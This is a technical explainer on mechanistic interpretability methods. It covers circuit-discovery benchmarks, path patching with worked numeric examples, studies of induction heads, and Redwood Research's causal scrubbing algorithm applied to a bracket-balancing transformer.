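Searches with counterfactual inputs generally gave the best distances. But the evaluation uses the same kinds of inputs, which gives these searches an advantage, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. The score on the known circuit doesn't depend on swaps in the evaluation, and the other two choices did slightly better on it. This result comes from only one small, specially trained model, but it is a reason not to treat the large gap on GPT-2 Small as proof that counterfactual inputs find more accurate circuits.

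*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark and fixed pairs. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The organisers scored the circuits on private test sets, with 1,000 examples for the names task but only 50 for the colour questions. For each task, they used only models with at least 75% accuracy.

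One team resampled the training data and discarded edges whose effects kept changing sign. Its method reached a distance of 0.01 on Qwen-2.5's names task, equal to the best existing method. Another team combined several existing methods and cut the distance on Qwen-2.5's colour questions from 0.05 to 0.04, a small gain for a test of 50 examples. Some submissions did worse than the strongest earlier methods on some tasks, although Arad and colleagues write that all of them matched or beat those methods. On Llama-3.1's colour questions, the first team's method had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a standard method. A third team's method had a distance of 0.57 on Qwen-2.5's names task, compared with 0.01 for the best existing method.

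### Repeating an experiment with different inputs

Using fixed pairs lets researchers compare methods, but it can't show whether a conclusion would hold for different pairs. Several recent studies tested this by changing the inputs and searching for a circuit again.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, corrupted GPT-2 Small's embeddings with noise at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. They conclude that the set of important components depends on the strength of the noise, and recommend testing a range of strengths rather than just one.

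In their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task of completing a year with a larger number, a search using mean values found 28 edges, while the same search using corrupted inputs found 16. The overlap was 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one. The 12 extra edges hardly affected accuracy, since the larger circuit disagreed with the full model on 19% of inputs and the smaller one on 20%.

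On a grammar task, the two searches found circuits of 24 and 25 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.96. The circuit was much more stable by this measure, but both versions disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of inputs. A circuit can therefore stay nearly the same when the counterfactual changes and still describe the model poorly.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies protein models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. It compares four ways of corrupting a repeated sequence, including masking amino acids and replacing them with biologically plausible substitutes. The resulting circuits shared a core set of components, and some corruptions added others. A circuit found with one kind of corruption was about equally faithful when evaluated with another.

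Circuits found with different inputs can differ even when the model uses the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their copying task the same and changed only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but each worked on the other's inputs. A core of edges shared across most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Even repeated searches with equally common words found different edges.

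To check that the test could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that each rule used different components. Using the same procedure on these models, they found circuits that differed in both their edges and their behaviour.

In other tasks, changing the inputs does seem to change the mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of each of four tasks, varying the wording, complexity, or subject matter. They tested whether a circuit found on one version remained faithful on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 had circuits that were faithful in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say which object is in a given box. In a version of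 Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

These results are consistent with the copying study. Rai and colleagues also included a copying task, and all nine of its pairs worked in both directions. Changing the words to be copied leaves the computation much the same, but finding the eighth object may require different steps from finding the first. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that rewording alone can activate different circuits, and argues that researchers can't try every possible wording.

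*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on a few chosen replacements. It calls a circuit patching-robust if the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance for every replacement value that a continuous range of inputs can produce. A verification program tries to prove this. A proof covers infinitely many replacements, but only for the listed reference inputs and the specified range.

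### What the outputs leave open

All these conclusions about circuits came from swaps made in only part of a network. Swapping the whole input shows only how the output depends on the input. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) classes the analysis of minimal pairs as a behavioural method, which treats the model as a black box. This makes it practical for models whose weights are secret, but it gives no insight into the internal process.

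Suppose that, in the names task, a model always picks the name that occurs once. It might count how often each name occurs, or it might find the person making the offer and lower that name's logit. If the two methods produce the same logits on every sentence, no choice of counterfactual sentence or output measure can distinguish them.

The small network has the same problem, because a network that adds 9x² to a separately tripled x matches its output on every input. The researcher can tell the two apart only by intervening inside them. Suppose the researcher keeps the input at 1 and replaces one intermediate value at a time with the value it has when the input is 2. The original network then outputs 30 when f0 is replaced, 42 when A is replaced, and 39 when f1 is replaced. In the other network, replacing the square or nine times the square gives 39, and replacing the tripled value gives 15.

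## Swapping the input along some paths only

Replacing intermediate values can distinguish two networks that compute the same function. An expression circuit lets a researcher do this by changing only stored inputs. The researcher first rewrites the graph so that every path from input to output starts at its own copy of the input node. Changing the value in one copy then changes only what that copy's path carries.

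### One input node for each path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this rewrite treeifying. A program works backward from the output. Whenever a node feeds more than one recipient, the program gives each recipient its own copy of that node and of everything that feeds it. The copies can share weights, since swapping inputs doesn't change the weights.

In the small network, this produces the two copies of A and the four input nodes. A program should avoid building these nodes when it swaps the whole input, but swapping along single paths requires them.

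The same step in algebra is to write out the formula in full and number each x separately. Substituting A(x) = f0(x) + x into G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x) gives

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

Numbering the four occurrences of x from left to right then gives

G_T(x1, x2, x3, x4) = f1(f0(x1) + x2) + f0(x3) + x4

If all four copies store the same x, G_T equals G(x), so the treeified graph computes the same function as the original. Each copy belongs to one path:

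- x1 passes through f0 and then f1.
- x2 skips f0 and passes through f1.
- x3 passes through f0 and skips f1.
- x4 skips both.

### What each path contributes

The next table uses 1 as the reference input and 2 as the counterfactual input, with f0 doubling and f1 squaring as before.

| Copies that store 2 | A, as f1 receives it | f1 | A, as Y receives it | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
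| none | 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| x1 | 5 | 25 | 3 | 28 | 16 |
| x2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 19 | 7 |
| x1 and x2 | 6 | 36 | 3 | 39 | 27 |
| x3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| x4 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| all four | 6 | 36 | 6 | 42 | 30 |

The four single swaps change the output by 16, 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 26, although the total effect is 30. The missing 4 appears only when x1 and x2 change together, because f1 squares their combined contribution. On the reference input f1 receives 3. The new x1 adds 2 to this, and the new x2 adds 1:

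(3 + 2 + 1)² = 9 + 16 + 7 + 4

The original value is 9, the separate effects are 16 and 7, and the interaction is 4 (2 × 2 × 1). The total effect is therefore 16 + 7 + 4 = 27.

Nothing in the network determines which path should get credit for the 4. If the researcher swaps x1 first, it accounts for 16 and x2 accounts for the remaining 11. In the opposite order, x2 accounts for 7 and x1 for 20. The other two copies don't have this problem, because their contributions reach the output by addition alone.

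### Patching a value swaps several copies at once

Overwriting a value with one saved from another input is usually called activation patching. It is equivalent to swapping every copy of the input whose path runs through that value. In the earlier results, patching f0 swapped x1 and x3 and gave 30, patching f1 swapped x1 and x2 and gave 39, and patching A swapped all four copies and gave 42. Patching A only where it feeds f1 also swaps just x1 and x2, so it also gives 39.

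Patching a whole node never gives 28, the result of swapping x1 alone. Patching f0 comes closest, but it also changes what f0 contributes directly to the output. A researcher who wants to know whether f1 uses the result of f0 needs to swap x1 alone.

Patching an edge isolates a single path only if the edge lies on no other path. If the small network's graph has a direct edge from f0 to f1, as a transformer's graph usually does, replacing the value on that edge gives 28. With a third layer, f2, the same edge would lie on two paths, because the result of f1 could reach the output through f2 or around it. Separating those paths would require two copies of f1.

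### Testing a claim about which paths matter

Path patching uses these swaps to test an explanatory circuit. In the general form that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defined, a hypothesis has four parts: a graph, a set of paths that are supposedly important, a measure d of how much two outputs differ, and a distribution of input pairs. The test puts the reference input x_r into the copies that belong to important paths and the counterfactual input x_c into all the others. If G_H(x_r, x_c) is the resulting output, the average unexplained effect is

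AUE(H) = E[d(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]

A perfect hypothesis has an average unexplained effect of zero. In practice, requiring an exact match on every pair would force the researcher to call nearly every path important or to study very few inputs, so the researcher uses the average to measure how close a hypothesis comes to perfect. The average can hide large errors on rare inputs, so a researcher who worries about rare failures could use the largest error instead.

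Dividing by the average total effect, ATE, which comes from swapping the whole input, gives a relative score:

proportion explained = 1 − AUE(H) / ATE

Suppose the hypothesis is that only the x1 path is unimportant. On the pair (1, 2), swapping x1 changes the output by 16, and the total effect is 30, so the proportion explained is 1 − 16/30, or about 47%. If the pair (1, 0) is equally common, swapping x1 there changes the output from 12 to 4, an effect of 8. The average unexplained effect is then 12 and the average total effect is 21, so the proportion explained falls to about 43%. The hypothesis that only x1 matters explains about 67% on the first pair, because swapping the other three copies changes the output from 12 to 22, an effect of 10.

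The score can be negative when two paths nearly cancel, because swapping the input along only one of them breaks the cancellation. Suppose a network outputs x − 0.9x, with one path for each term. Changing x from 1 to 2 in both terms raises the output from 0.1 to 0.2, but changing it only in the first term raises the output to 1.1. The unexplained effect is then 1, ten times the total effect of 0.1, so the score is −900%.

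A poor hypothesis can also score highly when d is the difference in loss. For example, suppose a classifier with two possible answers gives the right one a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. Swapping the whole input cuts that probability to 0.0001, for a loss of 9.21. A hypothesis that leaves the probability at 0.5, no better than chance, has a loss of 0.69 and still scores 93%. In such cases, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by the loss of a uniform guess, which is also 0.69 here. The score then drops to about 1%.

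### Using one counterfactual input or several

When a hypothesis has many unimportant paths, the researcher has to decide whether to give them all the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend doing so. Suppose three components compute the same number and a later node averages them. If all three receive one counterfactual input and each gives 6, the average is 6, as it would be in a normal run. With three different inputs, the components might give 2, 6 and 13, which average to 7. Perhaps no real input produces that value, and later parts of the network may respond to it in unusual ways. Sharing an input also matters for paths that cancel, as in the last example, because they cancel only if they carry the same input.

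The appendix to Redwood Research's *Causal scrubbing* (2022) favors a single input less strongly, treating single and independent inputs as tests of slightly different hypotheses. Independent inputs allow more swaps, so a hypothesis that passes this test makes a more specific claim. But the appendix rejects giving every unimportant node its own input, partly because a network's parts may depend on some of the usual correlations between their inputs.

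### Pearl's path-specific effect

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causality, had already defined path-specific effects for causal models. In his definition, the selected path receives the new value and all other paths keep the old one. Suppose a training course raises wages because people learn skills and because some of them then move to a city. The effect along the skills path is the change in wages if people gained the skills but were no more likely to move than people who didn't take the course.

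Path patching does the same in a network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that G_H is the deterministic version of this quantity, where Pearl's selected paths are the unimportant ones. If the hypothesis concerns a node instead of a path, the corresponding quantity is the natural indirect effect through that node, which for f1 is 39 − 12 = 27. A program can compute such effects for a neural network, but a social scientist has to estimate them under assumptions, because nobody can observe a person who took the course for the purposes of skill but not for the purposes of moving.

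### Avoiding the full tree

The number of paths doubles with every skip connection, and it grows even faster if each attention head is treated separately. Each attention layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, so a path can pass it in 13 ways, through one of the heads or along the skip connection. It can pass the MLP layer that follows in 2 ways. Over 12 such pairs of layers this gives 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion paths, even before counting token positions separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* states that path-level tests are often intractable because of this exponential growth, and omits them from its experiments.

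Programs can still test many hypotheses about paths, because most copies of a node in the tree hold the same value. A program has to compute a second version of a node only if two copies of that node receive different mixtures of inputs. Swapping x1 alone, for example, requires two versions of f0 and two of A, but only one of f1. To test the claim that every path through an attention head is unimportant, a program can run the model on the counterfactual input, save the head's output, and insert it into a run on the reference input. These two forward passes give the same result as changing a very large number of input nodes in the tree.

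The earliest form of path patching never builds a tree. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the names task in GPT-2 Small, introduced it to measure how much one head, the sender, affects one or more later components, the receivers. As *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) sets it out, the procedure takes four forward passes. With f0 as sender and f1 as receiver, it would run as follows on the small network:

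1. Run the network on 1 and save its values.
2. Run it on 2 and save the sender's value, 4.
3. Run it on 1 with the sender set to 4, and save the value the receiver would now have, (4 + 1)² = 25.
4. Run it on 1 again with only the receiver set to 25. The output is 25 + 3 = 28.

In GPT-2 Small, the third pass freezes the other attention heads at their values on the reference input but recomputes the MLP layers and layer normalisation. The study therefore measures the effect of several routes from sender to receiver together, including those through the MLP layers but not those through another head, and calls them a single path.

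Finding a whole circuit with path patching means repeating the procedure for many pairs of components. The usual search starts with the logits as receiver and every head as a possible sender, then makes each influential head a receiver in turn. To speed this up, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, first discarded heads whose activations hardly differ between the reference and counterfactual inputs, then ran path patching on the rest. In four models with up to 7 billion weights, pruning removed 56% of the search space on average, and the combined method was 60% to 93% faster than ordinary path patching. Pruning alone could not replace the search, because it kept more heads for the same performance. Andersen and colleagues judged the circuits partly by their overlap with those from ordinary path patching. The overlap shows that the faster method finds much the same heads, but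 not that either method finds the right ones. On one task, a pruned circuit performed better than the path patching circuit while overlapping with it less.

### How induction heads work

The first detailed test of general path patching was on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that raises the probability of token B when token A appears again in a text where B followed A earlier. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common endings such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability.

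An attention head computes three lists of numbers from the residual stream: a query for the position that receives information, and a key and a value for a position it can draw from. The more closely the query matches the key, the more of the value the head carries over to the receiving position.

In the simplest account, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021, two heads in different layers work together:

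1. At "athan", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back, to the first "N". It adds a record to the stream at "athan" that the previous token was "N".
2. At the second "N", the induction head computes a query from the token "N". This query matches the key at "athan", which comes from the record of the previous token.
3. The induction head carries over the value at "athan", which represents the token "athan" itself, and this raises that token's logit.

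The first head is necessary because the embedding at "athan" contains no information about the token before it. An induction head is therefore useless in the first layer of a transformer. The account also specifies a path into each of the induction head's three inputs, so a researcher can test the account by swapping tokens along all the other paths.

### Testing the simplest account

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran this test on a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers, trained on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. The researchers used plots of the attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) Their data was the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts that the model had not seen in training, and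 their graph included the loss at every token.

The baseline sent a random other text through every path that includes either induction head, and the reference text through all other paths. This changed the loss per token by an average of 0.702 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly doubling or halving the probability of the actual next token. The proportion explained uses this baseline in place of the total effect, so a hypothesis that scores 0% does no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant.

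Under the first hypothesis, the value and the query each depend only on the token at its own position, which reaches the induction head through the skip connection, and the key depends only on the output of head 0.0. Tested separately, the claims about the value, query and key explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%, but together they explained only 28.2%.

The three claims leave 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% unexplained when tested separately, which adds up to about 134%, but they leave 71.8% unexplained when tested together. The failures overlap, so the joint result could not have been calculated from the separate ones. The simplest account misses most of what the two heads do in this model.

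The researchers then looked at the paths they had left out. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so their outputs contain a transformed copy of the current token. An induction head could have learned to read this copy as well as the original embedding. To test this, they let the current token reach the query and the value through all eight first-layer heads. For the query, they spliced two texts, taking the current token from the reference text and every earlier token from the counterfactual text. For the key, they let the token before the match pass through any first-layer head but removed all earlier tokens.

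| Input to the induction heads | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The value and the query each improved by more than 20 percentage points, so much of the first hypothesis's failure came from treating the skip connection as the only source of the current token. The key barely improved, which suggested that it depends on more than one preceding token, since the new version excluded tokens further back.

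A plot of head 0.6 supported the same conclusion, because it showed the head attending to several recent tokens. This could let an induction head match two or three tokens in a row instead of one, which the researchers call long induction. They let the query and the key use a window of three tokens, the shortest that worked well. This raised the proportion explained from 52.5% to 59.5% for these two inputs together, and from 48.6% to 55.2% for the full hypothesis.

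To find out what was still missing, they examined single texts token by token. For each token, they averaged the signed change in loss over many counterfactual texts, a procedure they call path patching attribution. One text about a musician mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". After the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model was worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" was lower. But its loss was higher on repeated names such as "Newport", even when no repeated phrase came before them.

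The researchers concluded that head 1.5 has a second function, which they call parroting. It copies words that have already appeared in the text and are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them. The researchers then measured the three-token hypothesis on two narrower sets of tokens. On tokens where induction helps, the average unexplained effect was 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, so 76% was explained. On less common tokens that repeat for any reason, the unexplained effect was 0.777 against 1.444, so 46% was explained. The hypothesis describes induction much better than repetition in general, as expected if the head also parrots. The evidence is less clear if the comparison is with the full dataset, where the same calculation gives only 44%.

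Adding paths that let head 1.5 find a word by the word itself raised the proportion explained to 73.5%. The remaining gap is equivalent to about 0.19 in loss per token. Some of the improvement from 28.2% would be expected whichever paths were added, since calling every path important gives 100% by definition. The study doesn't report how much adding the same number of arbitrary paths raises the score. The order of the results is better evidence for the refinements than the final score, because specific additions helped where the attention patterns suggested they would, while the revised key, which cut off earlier tokens, helped very little.

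### Numbers before a hyphen

In the same study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also applied path patching to GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The prompts had the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100. The models tend to continue with a somewhat larger number and favour round ones. To find the heads that use the first number, the researchers tested each head separately by sending a prompt with a different number through every path that includes the head and measuring the KL divergence over 100 pairs of prompts. The MLP layers otherwise kept the reference input.

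Adding random noise to the number's embedding instead affected more heads. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 Small suggest why. The model normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time.

| Paths that receive the new input | Probability of a number, with noise | Probability of a number, with another number |
|---|---|---|
| Through head 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Through head 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Through any head | 26.9% | 88.1% |

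Unlike swapping in another number, adding noise can make the number unrecognisable as a number. The two heads may therefore help the model recognise that a number comes before the hyphen without affecting which number follows. The researchers present this as speculation, and say that nobody can decide conclusively which method gives the better picture without knowing the true mechanism. But the swap matches their question more closely, because they wanted to know which heads use the particular number.

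Building hypotheses by hand takes a lot of work, so they also tried adding heads in order of their individual effects. In GPT-2 Small, treating only heads 9.1 and 8.8 as important explained 72.8% of the effect, and 8 of the 144 heads explained 98.0%. These scores are much higher than the first ones for induction, but the task is much narrower, since all the prompts share one sentence. The hypothesis also always gives the correct input to every path that avoids the attention heads.

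### Later findings about induction heads

Later studies support the idea that induction heads match more than one token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied two induction heads in GPT-2 Small with an auxiliary network that splits activations into more interpretable features. In head 5.1, the leading features responded when at least two preceding tokens matched. Head 5.5 mostly handled shorter matches. This difference may help explain why models have several induction heads that at first seem redundant, but the evidence comes from reading only the ten leading features of each head.

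*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) proves that a transformer with two attention layers can do such matching by comparing the last k tokens with every earlier stretch of k tokens. First-layer heads collect the preceding tokens, and one second-layer head compares them. In the simplest case, every position in the stretch counts equally, and an earlier stretch with m matching tokens gets a weight of e^(βm). The model's attention weights determine β.

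Suppose k is 2. One earlier stretch matches both tokens and is followed by C, while two others match only one token and are followed by D. If β = 1, C has a weight of e² = 7.4 and D has a weight of 2e = 5.4, so the model gives C a probability of 0.58. If β = 5, C's probability rises to 0.99. The simplest account of induction corresponds to a large β. With a smaller β, the circuit also uses partial matches, which helps when exact matches are rare. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in transformers that they trained on artificial sequences. Stretches with no matching token still get a weight of 1, so the formula also predicts a little copying without any match. This resembles parroting, but the formula gives every unmatched stretch the same weight, whereas head 1.5 seemed to favour particular words.

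Measurements on a much larger model are consistent with this. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on passages from four novels. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to a match of one token, 101 attended more as the match got longer. Most heads also divided their attention among several functions. For the median head, the largest function accounted for only 23% of attention, excluding tokens that absorb attention without contributing information. Head 1.5's two functions so look fairly typical. However, Oskin mostly measured where the heads attended, which does not establish that the attended tokens affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers.

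Paths also interact in real induction circuits. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. These models have previous-token heads and next-token heads, which attend one position to the right. Both kinds feed the same later copying step, and removing either disrupts it, so the two separate losses can add up to more than the whole induction effect. In the small network, by contrast, the separate effects of x1 and x2 add up to less than their joint effect.

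Researchers disagree more about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argued in 2022 that induction heads play a major part in it, even in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, giving each model ten examples of a task. Some heads score highly as both types, so they removed induction heads while sparing the top-scoring function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top-scoring induction heads still lowered accuracy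 considerably.

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. The 2022 study measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more for this measure than function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. They also found that many function vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later, while no head changed in the opposite direction.

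The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences from their earlier parts. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, and a model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This experiment removed even the induction heads that might also carry task information, so it doesn't directly contradict Yin and Steinhardt's result. Predicting an artificial sequence also depends on finding earlier occurrences of the same tokens, while a model that has to give the opposite of a new word can't copy the answer from its examples.

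## Swaps that an explanation says should change nothing

Path patching tests which routes through a network matter, but not what the values on those routes represent. A researcher might correctly identify an attention head that matters for a prediction but be wrong that it detects repeated names. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in December 2022, uses input swaps to test both kinds of claim.

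If a node represents only one feature of the input, a researcher can feed everything upstream of that node a different input with the same feature, and the network's behaviour should stay the same. If a whole branch of the network is irrelevant, the researcher can feed it any input. Causal scrubbing makes many of these swaps in a single run, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

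### The three parts of a hypothesis

Before running the test, the researcher has to turn an informal explanation into three objects:

- A graph G of the model. The researcher may rewrite it, as long as it gives the same output as the model on every input in the dataset.
- An interpretation graph I, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- A correspondence between them, which pairs each node of I with a node of G. Two nodes of I can't share a partner, and wherever I has an edge, G must have an edge between the partners.

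The input and output nodes of I correspond to those of G. Any node of G with no corresponding node in I is unimportant under the hypothesis. G usually includes the loss, so its output is a single number.

The correspondence doesn't specify how to read a feature off an activation, so the test checks only which inputs are interchangeable at a node. For example, the hypothesis that a node represents whether the first number in the input is greater than 3 divides the inputs into two groups. The opposite feature, whether the first number is at most 3, gives the same two groups, so both hypotheses allow exactly the same swaps at that node. Redwood's *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that the test therefore supports a weaker claim than people usually want to make, and that some incorrect hypotheses will pass.

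Rewriting G allows more detailed claims. If a researcher thinks only one direction in an activation matters, they can split the activation into the part along that direction and the remainder, then treat the remainder as unimportant. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* does the same with formulas that predict an activation. The researcher writes the activation as the prediction plus an error, then replaces the error with the error from a random input. A poor formula leaves important information in the error, so the swap hurts the network's performance.

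### One run of the algorithm

In the published example, each input consists of three numbers and a label, true or false. The model has nodes A, B and C, which read the numbers, and a node D, which combines their results. The hypothesis is that A tests whether the first number is greater than 3, B tests whether the second number is greater than 3, and D computes whether at least one test succeeded. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number are unimportant.

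The example compares the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), which are both labelled true.

| Node | Feature | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first number above 3 | true | true | yes |
| B | second number above 3 | true | false | no |
| D | A or B | true | true | yes |

The algorithm starts at the output and works backward, drawing a new input for each node it reaches. With (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, a run could go as follows. (Apart from the two published inputs, the numbers are invented.)

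1. The label keeps its value from the reference input, true.
2. For D, the program draws an input that agrees with (5, 6, 7) on D's feature. Suppose it draws (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, it draws an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on A's feature, so the first number has to be above 3. Suppose it draws (9, 2, 1).
4. For B, it draws an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on B's feature, so the second number has to be 3 or less. Suppose it draws (1, 3, 8).
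5. For C, it draws any input.
6. A receives the 9, but takes its second and third numbers from another random input, because only the first should matter to A. In the same way, B receives the 3 and takes its other two numbers at random.

In step 4, B receives 3 instead of 6, the second number of the reference input, so B's feature changes from true to false. The hypothesis permits this because D has already switched to an input on which only A's test succeeds. If the hypothesis is correct, D still computes true and the loss hardly changes.

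The program repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results to get the scrubbed loss, which the researcher compares with the model's ordinary loss. The researcher uses the interpretation graph only to determine which swaps are allowed, and doesn't compare the graph's outputs with the model's.

All the unimportant inputs to a node share one random sample. Otherwise the result would depend on how the researcher represented the graph, such as whether an attention layer is one node or eight. The remaining paths each get their own input, as in a treeified graph, so the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

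### The widest set of swaps

A theorem in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* addresses the concern that the algorithm might favor swaps that disturb the network only slightly. The theorem applies to all the ways of assigning inputs to the copies of the input node in which, at every node of the interpretation graph, each combination of incoming features occurs as often as it does in the ordinary data. Among these assignments, the algorithm's has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random.

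Suppose a dataset has four equally likely inputs, a, b, c and d, and the hypothesis is that one branch carries only a feature that is 0 for a and b and 1 for c and d. An ordinary run gives the branch the same input as the rest of the network, so only 4 pairs of inputs are possible, with an entropy of 2 bits. Causal scrubbing also lets the branch receive the other input with the same feature value, which makes 8 equally likely pairs, or 3 bits. Allowing all 16 pairs would give 4 bits, but in half of them the branch would receive an input with a different feature value.

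The proof uses two properties of the algorithm. First, each node's input, taken by itself, follows the distribution of the data, because choosing an input at random and then drawing at random from the inputs that agree with it is equivalent to choosing one input at random. Second, once the value of a feature is fixed, the algorithm chooses the inputs above and below that node independently. Any other assignment that meets the conditions would contain some extra dependence between inputs, which would lower its entropy.

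A researcher could also look for the swaps that hurt performance most, among those the hypothesis allows. This would be a stricter test than using the most random set of swaps, which may not be the most damaging, and it could reject some of the false hypotheses that causal scrubbing accepts.

### Why random inputs replace zeros and means

Earlier studies often tested whether a component was unimportant by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over the dataset (mean ablation). Redwood's researchers prefer resampling, which replaces the output with the one the component produces on a random other input. They argue that "unimportant" should mean that the network does not use any information in the output about the current input, though it may still need the output to look normal. Requiring that the network never use the output at all would be too strict, because replacing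 the output with an enormous number would wreck almost any network. Resampling removes the information about the current input but keeps the normal range of values.

Suppose a component outputs 1 or −1 equally often, and the next layer squares this value. The square is always 1, so the network doesn't use the sign. Mean ablation would replace the output with its mean, 0. The square would then be 0, which never happens in a normal run, and the component would appear to matter. Resampling the output would leave the square at 1.

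Setting a component to zero can also make it look unimportant when the network normally uses it. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off components during training. The network normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned to rely on M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero activates this backup, so performance barely falls. Replacing M2's output with its output on another input doesn't activate the backup, so the network uses the wrong information from M2. The appendix describes this example as somewhat unrealistic.

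In another of its examples, a network predicts a number, and setting one irrelevant component to its mean happens to make the prediction larger. Mean ablation therefore makes the errors worse on data where the network usually predicts too high and reduces them where it usually predicts too low. Neither change is evidence of what the component contributes in normal use.

A drawback of resampling is that a random input can carry confident but wrong information, so a hypothesis that misses one pathway may end up with a worse loss than a network with no information at all. This happened in Redwood's first detailed test.

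### A network that checks brackets

The first test used a small transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. Redwood's researchers had trained it to classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if every bracket that opens also closes in the right order, so "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. The network classified 99.99% of the random strings used in the experiment correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

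A program can use two tests to check whether a string of brackets is balanced. The count test checks whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The depth test goes from left to right and checks whether the nesting depth ever falls below zero, as it does at the third bracket of "())(". This network reads from right to left, which works equally well.

The researchers had already studied the network by other methods, and divided their explanation into three claims:

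1. Three heads pass all the important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test, combined with a check that the string starts with an opening bracket. Head 2.1 carries the result of the depth test.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely only on information stored at the first bracket. Part of it comes from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of brackets that are opening ones.
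3. Head 2.1 draws on every position, where it finds whether the depth test failed at that point.

They scored each combination of claims by the percentage of loss recovered:

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the network's ordinary loss and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_shuffled, which was 4.30 here, is its loss when its answers are paired with the labels of other strings. A hypothesis that the network's output is unrelated to its input scores 0%, and a perfect hypothesis scores 100%.

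| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |

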